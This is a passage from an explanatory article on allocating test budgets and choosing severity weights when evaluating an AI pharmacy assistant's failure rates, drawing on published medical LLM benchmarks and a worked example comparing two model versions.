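The rule requires an expected failure rate, θ, for each topic before testing begins. If the tester expects 5% for overdose and 1% for the rest, the overdose allotment with c = 100 rises from 182 to 360 tests. (Strigini and Littlewood print the rule without the square root, which would give about 650.) Estimating θ from a small pilot is risky. Two overdose tests without a failure would suggest that θ is zero, and the rule would then give overdose no further tests.

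*TS-Neyman* also describes the opposite error, where a type looks highly variable by chance and gets too many tests. Its remedy is to keep a range of plausible values for each type and update it after every result. Before each new test, a program draws one value from each range and picks the type where, given those values, a test would help most. Types with few results have wide ranges, so they keep getting some tests.

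*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes another way to get the missing figure. The researchers gave a small model a multiple-choice test and measured how much its answers to each question varied in meaning. They used that variation to group the questions and divide the budget for testing a larger model. This allocation beat equal and proportional allocation at nearly every budget size and came close to allocation based on the true variances. However, the researchers were estimating accuracy on a benchmark, where every question counts the same.

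*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji, 2026) uses severity to guide the search for failures. The method was tested on 824 recorded trials of AI agents in 70 airline customer-service scenarios, with a fixed impact score for each scenario. A program chose which scenario to run next based on its impact score, its description and the failures found so far. With 50 trials, the program recovered 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% for an even split of trials. The advantage shrank as the budget approached the full 824. Because the program selects for failures, a pharmacy would still need to reweight its results to reflect actual use.

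If a pharmacist has to grade the overdose replies, those tests will cost more, and the tester should divide each topic's weight by the square root of the cost of one test. If an overdose test costs 25 times as much as any other and c is 1,000, a budget for 2,000 ordinary tests pays for about 67 overdose tests and 333 others. Developing a good automatic grader for overdose replies might therefore be the best use of the pharmacy's money.

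Both severity allotments in the table also call for more overdose tests than the 100 overdose requests in the log can supply. Rewording those requests would add little, for the reasons given in the shop example. The pharmacy could search a longer log, or ask pharmacists and poison-centre staff to write new messages. If the tester doubts the 0.1% share, they can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible shares, as Tunctürk and colleagues did for their chemicals.

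### Who decides how bad a failure is

The plan's weakest point is the choice of c. Raising c from 100 to 1,000 increases the overdose allotment from 182 tests to 1,001, and nothing in the log helps to choose between the two values.

Published medical benchmarks use different severity weights, so the choice of weights for the pharmacy remains open. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical help that people need, weights scenarios from 1 for controls to 4 for emergencies where minutes matter. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. With equal failure rates, the pharmacy's overdose level would get 8 tests at a severity of 4 and 47 tests at a severity of 24.

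The NOHARM weights came from a search for values that kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is a sensible aim for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that patients would accept 24 mild harms to avoid one severe harm. IatroBench reports that three of its main findings held with and without the weights. The pharmacy can't rely on a similar check, because its choice of weight determines how many tests it runs.

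Severity varies between failures on the same topic, so a single c for each topic is only an average. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) classified the failures of a system that reviews patients' prescriptions. About 48% would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure was potentially severe. In a case where nobody had mentioned an emergency, the system recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a heart medicine, without understanding why the patient was taking it.

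Most of the pharmacy assistant's life-threatening failures could come from ordinary dosage questions rather than overdose messages. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of dosage questions and one in 100 of those failures is life-threatening. That makes 60 life-threatening failures per million requests. If it fails on 5% of overdose messages and half of those failures are life-threatening, they add only 25 per million. Moving tests from dosage to overdose would then make the larger group of life-threatening failures harder to find. The tester could instead split dosage into two levels, with one for medicines such as warfarin and methotrexate, where a small dosing error can be dangerous.

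People who rate severity will disagree. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) had clinicians sort harmful advice into the World Health Organization's five classes, from no harm to death, and kept the more severe rating when two clinicians differed. This rule is cautious but pushes ratings upwards, so a company that copies it should report how often its raters disagreed.

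Strigini and Littlewood recommend stricter requirements for critical parts. The company can apply this by setting a separate limit for each class of failure, so it doesn't need to weigh one kind of harm against another. One series of tests can cover several classes if it is large enough for the class that needs the most tests. To show with 95% confidence that the overdose failure rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 tests without an overdose failure.

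This still involves a judgement about severity. Under the rule above, with equal failure rates, 299 tests correspond to a c of about 176. But a pharmacist, a regulator or a patient can dispute a limit of "fewer than one bad reply in 100 overdose messages" much more easily than a weight of 176. The pharmacy should write down the limit and the names of the people who chose it before it sees any results.

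### Reporting the results

Suppose the tester uses the allotment with c = 100 and compares two versions of the new model.

| Topic | Share of use | Tests per version | Failures, version A | Failures, version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dosage | 60% | 1,092 | 11 | 9 |
| Side effects | 29.9% | 544 | 8 | 8 |
| Refills | 10% | 182 | 1 | 1 |
| Overdose | 0.1% | 182 | 9 | 18 |
| Failure rate weighted by use | | | 1.10% | 1.00% |

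The last row estimates how often customers would get a bad reply. The raw totals of 29 and 36 failures in 2,000 tests would give rates of 1.45% and 1.8%, which are too high, as the equal-numbers suite's rate was for the shop. Version B has the lower weighted failure rate, but it fails twice as often on overdose messages.

A blended score that multiplies each failure by its severity doesn't resolve this. Ignoring chance variation, version B scores better if an overdose failure counts less than about 22 times as much as any other failure, and version A scores better if it counts more. A manager who saw only the blended score couldn't tell that the choice between versions depended on the weight given to overdose failures.

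The tester should therefore report the usage-weighted rate and give overdose its own line, with the number of tests and a confidence interval. For version A, the usage-weighted rate is 1.10% (95% interval about 0.6% to 1.6%), and the overdose failure rate is 4.9% (roughly 2% to 9%). On another line, the tester should give the number of failures in the toddler tests, without estimating how often they would occur in use.

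Some medical evaluations already separate their results in this way. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) rates scenarios from 1 to 5 for risk and reports the two highest levels separately. The six models scored on average 13.3% lower in those scenarios than in ordinary ones. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), every model had a better average safety score than the hospital ward's doctors. The study also counted the cases in which serious harm was likely. The six best models had such cases at no more than half the ward's rate, but no model avoided them entirely.

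With a limit of 1% on overdose failures, the pharmacy would release neither version. Someone would read the 27 failed overdose replies, and the developers would try to fix the cause. The tester would then need new overdose messages, because a model adjusted to pass the old 182 may still fail on others.
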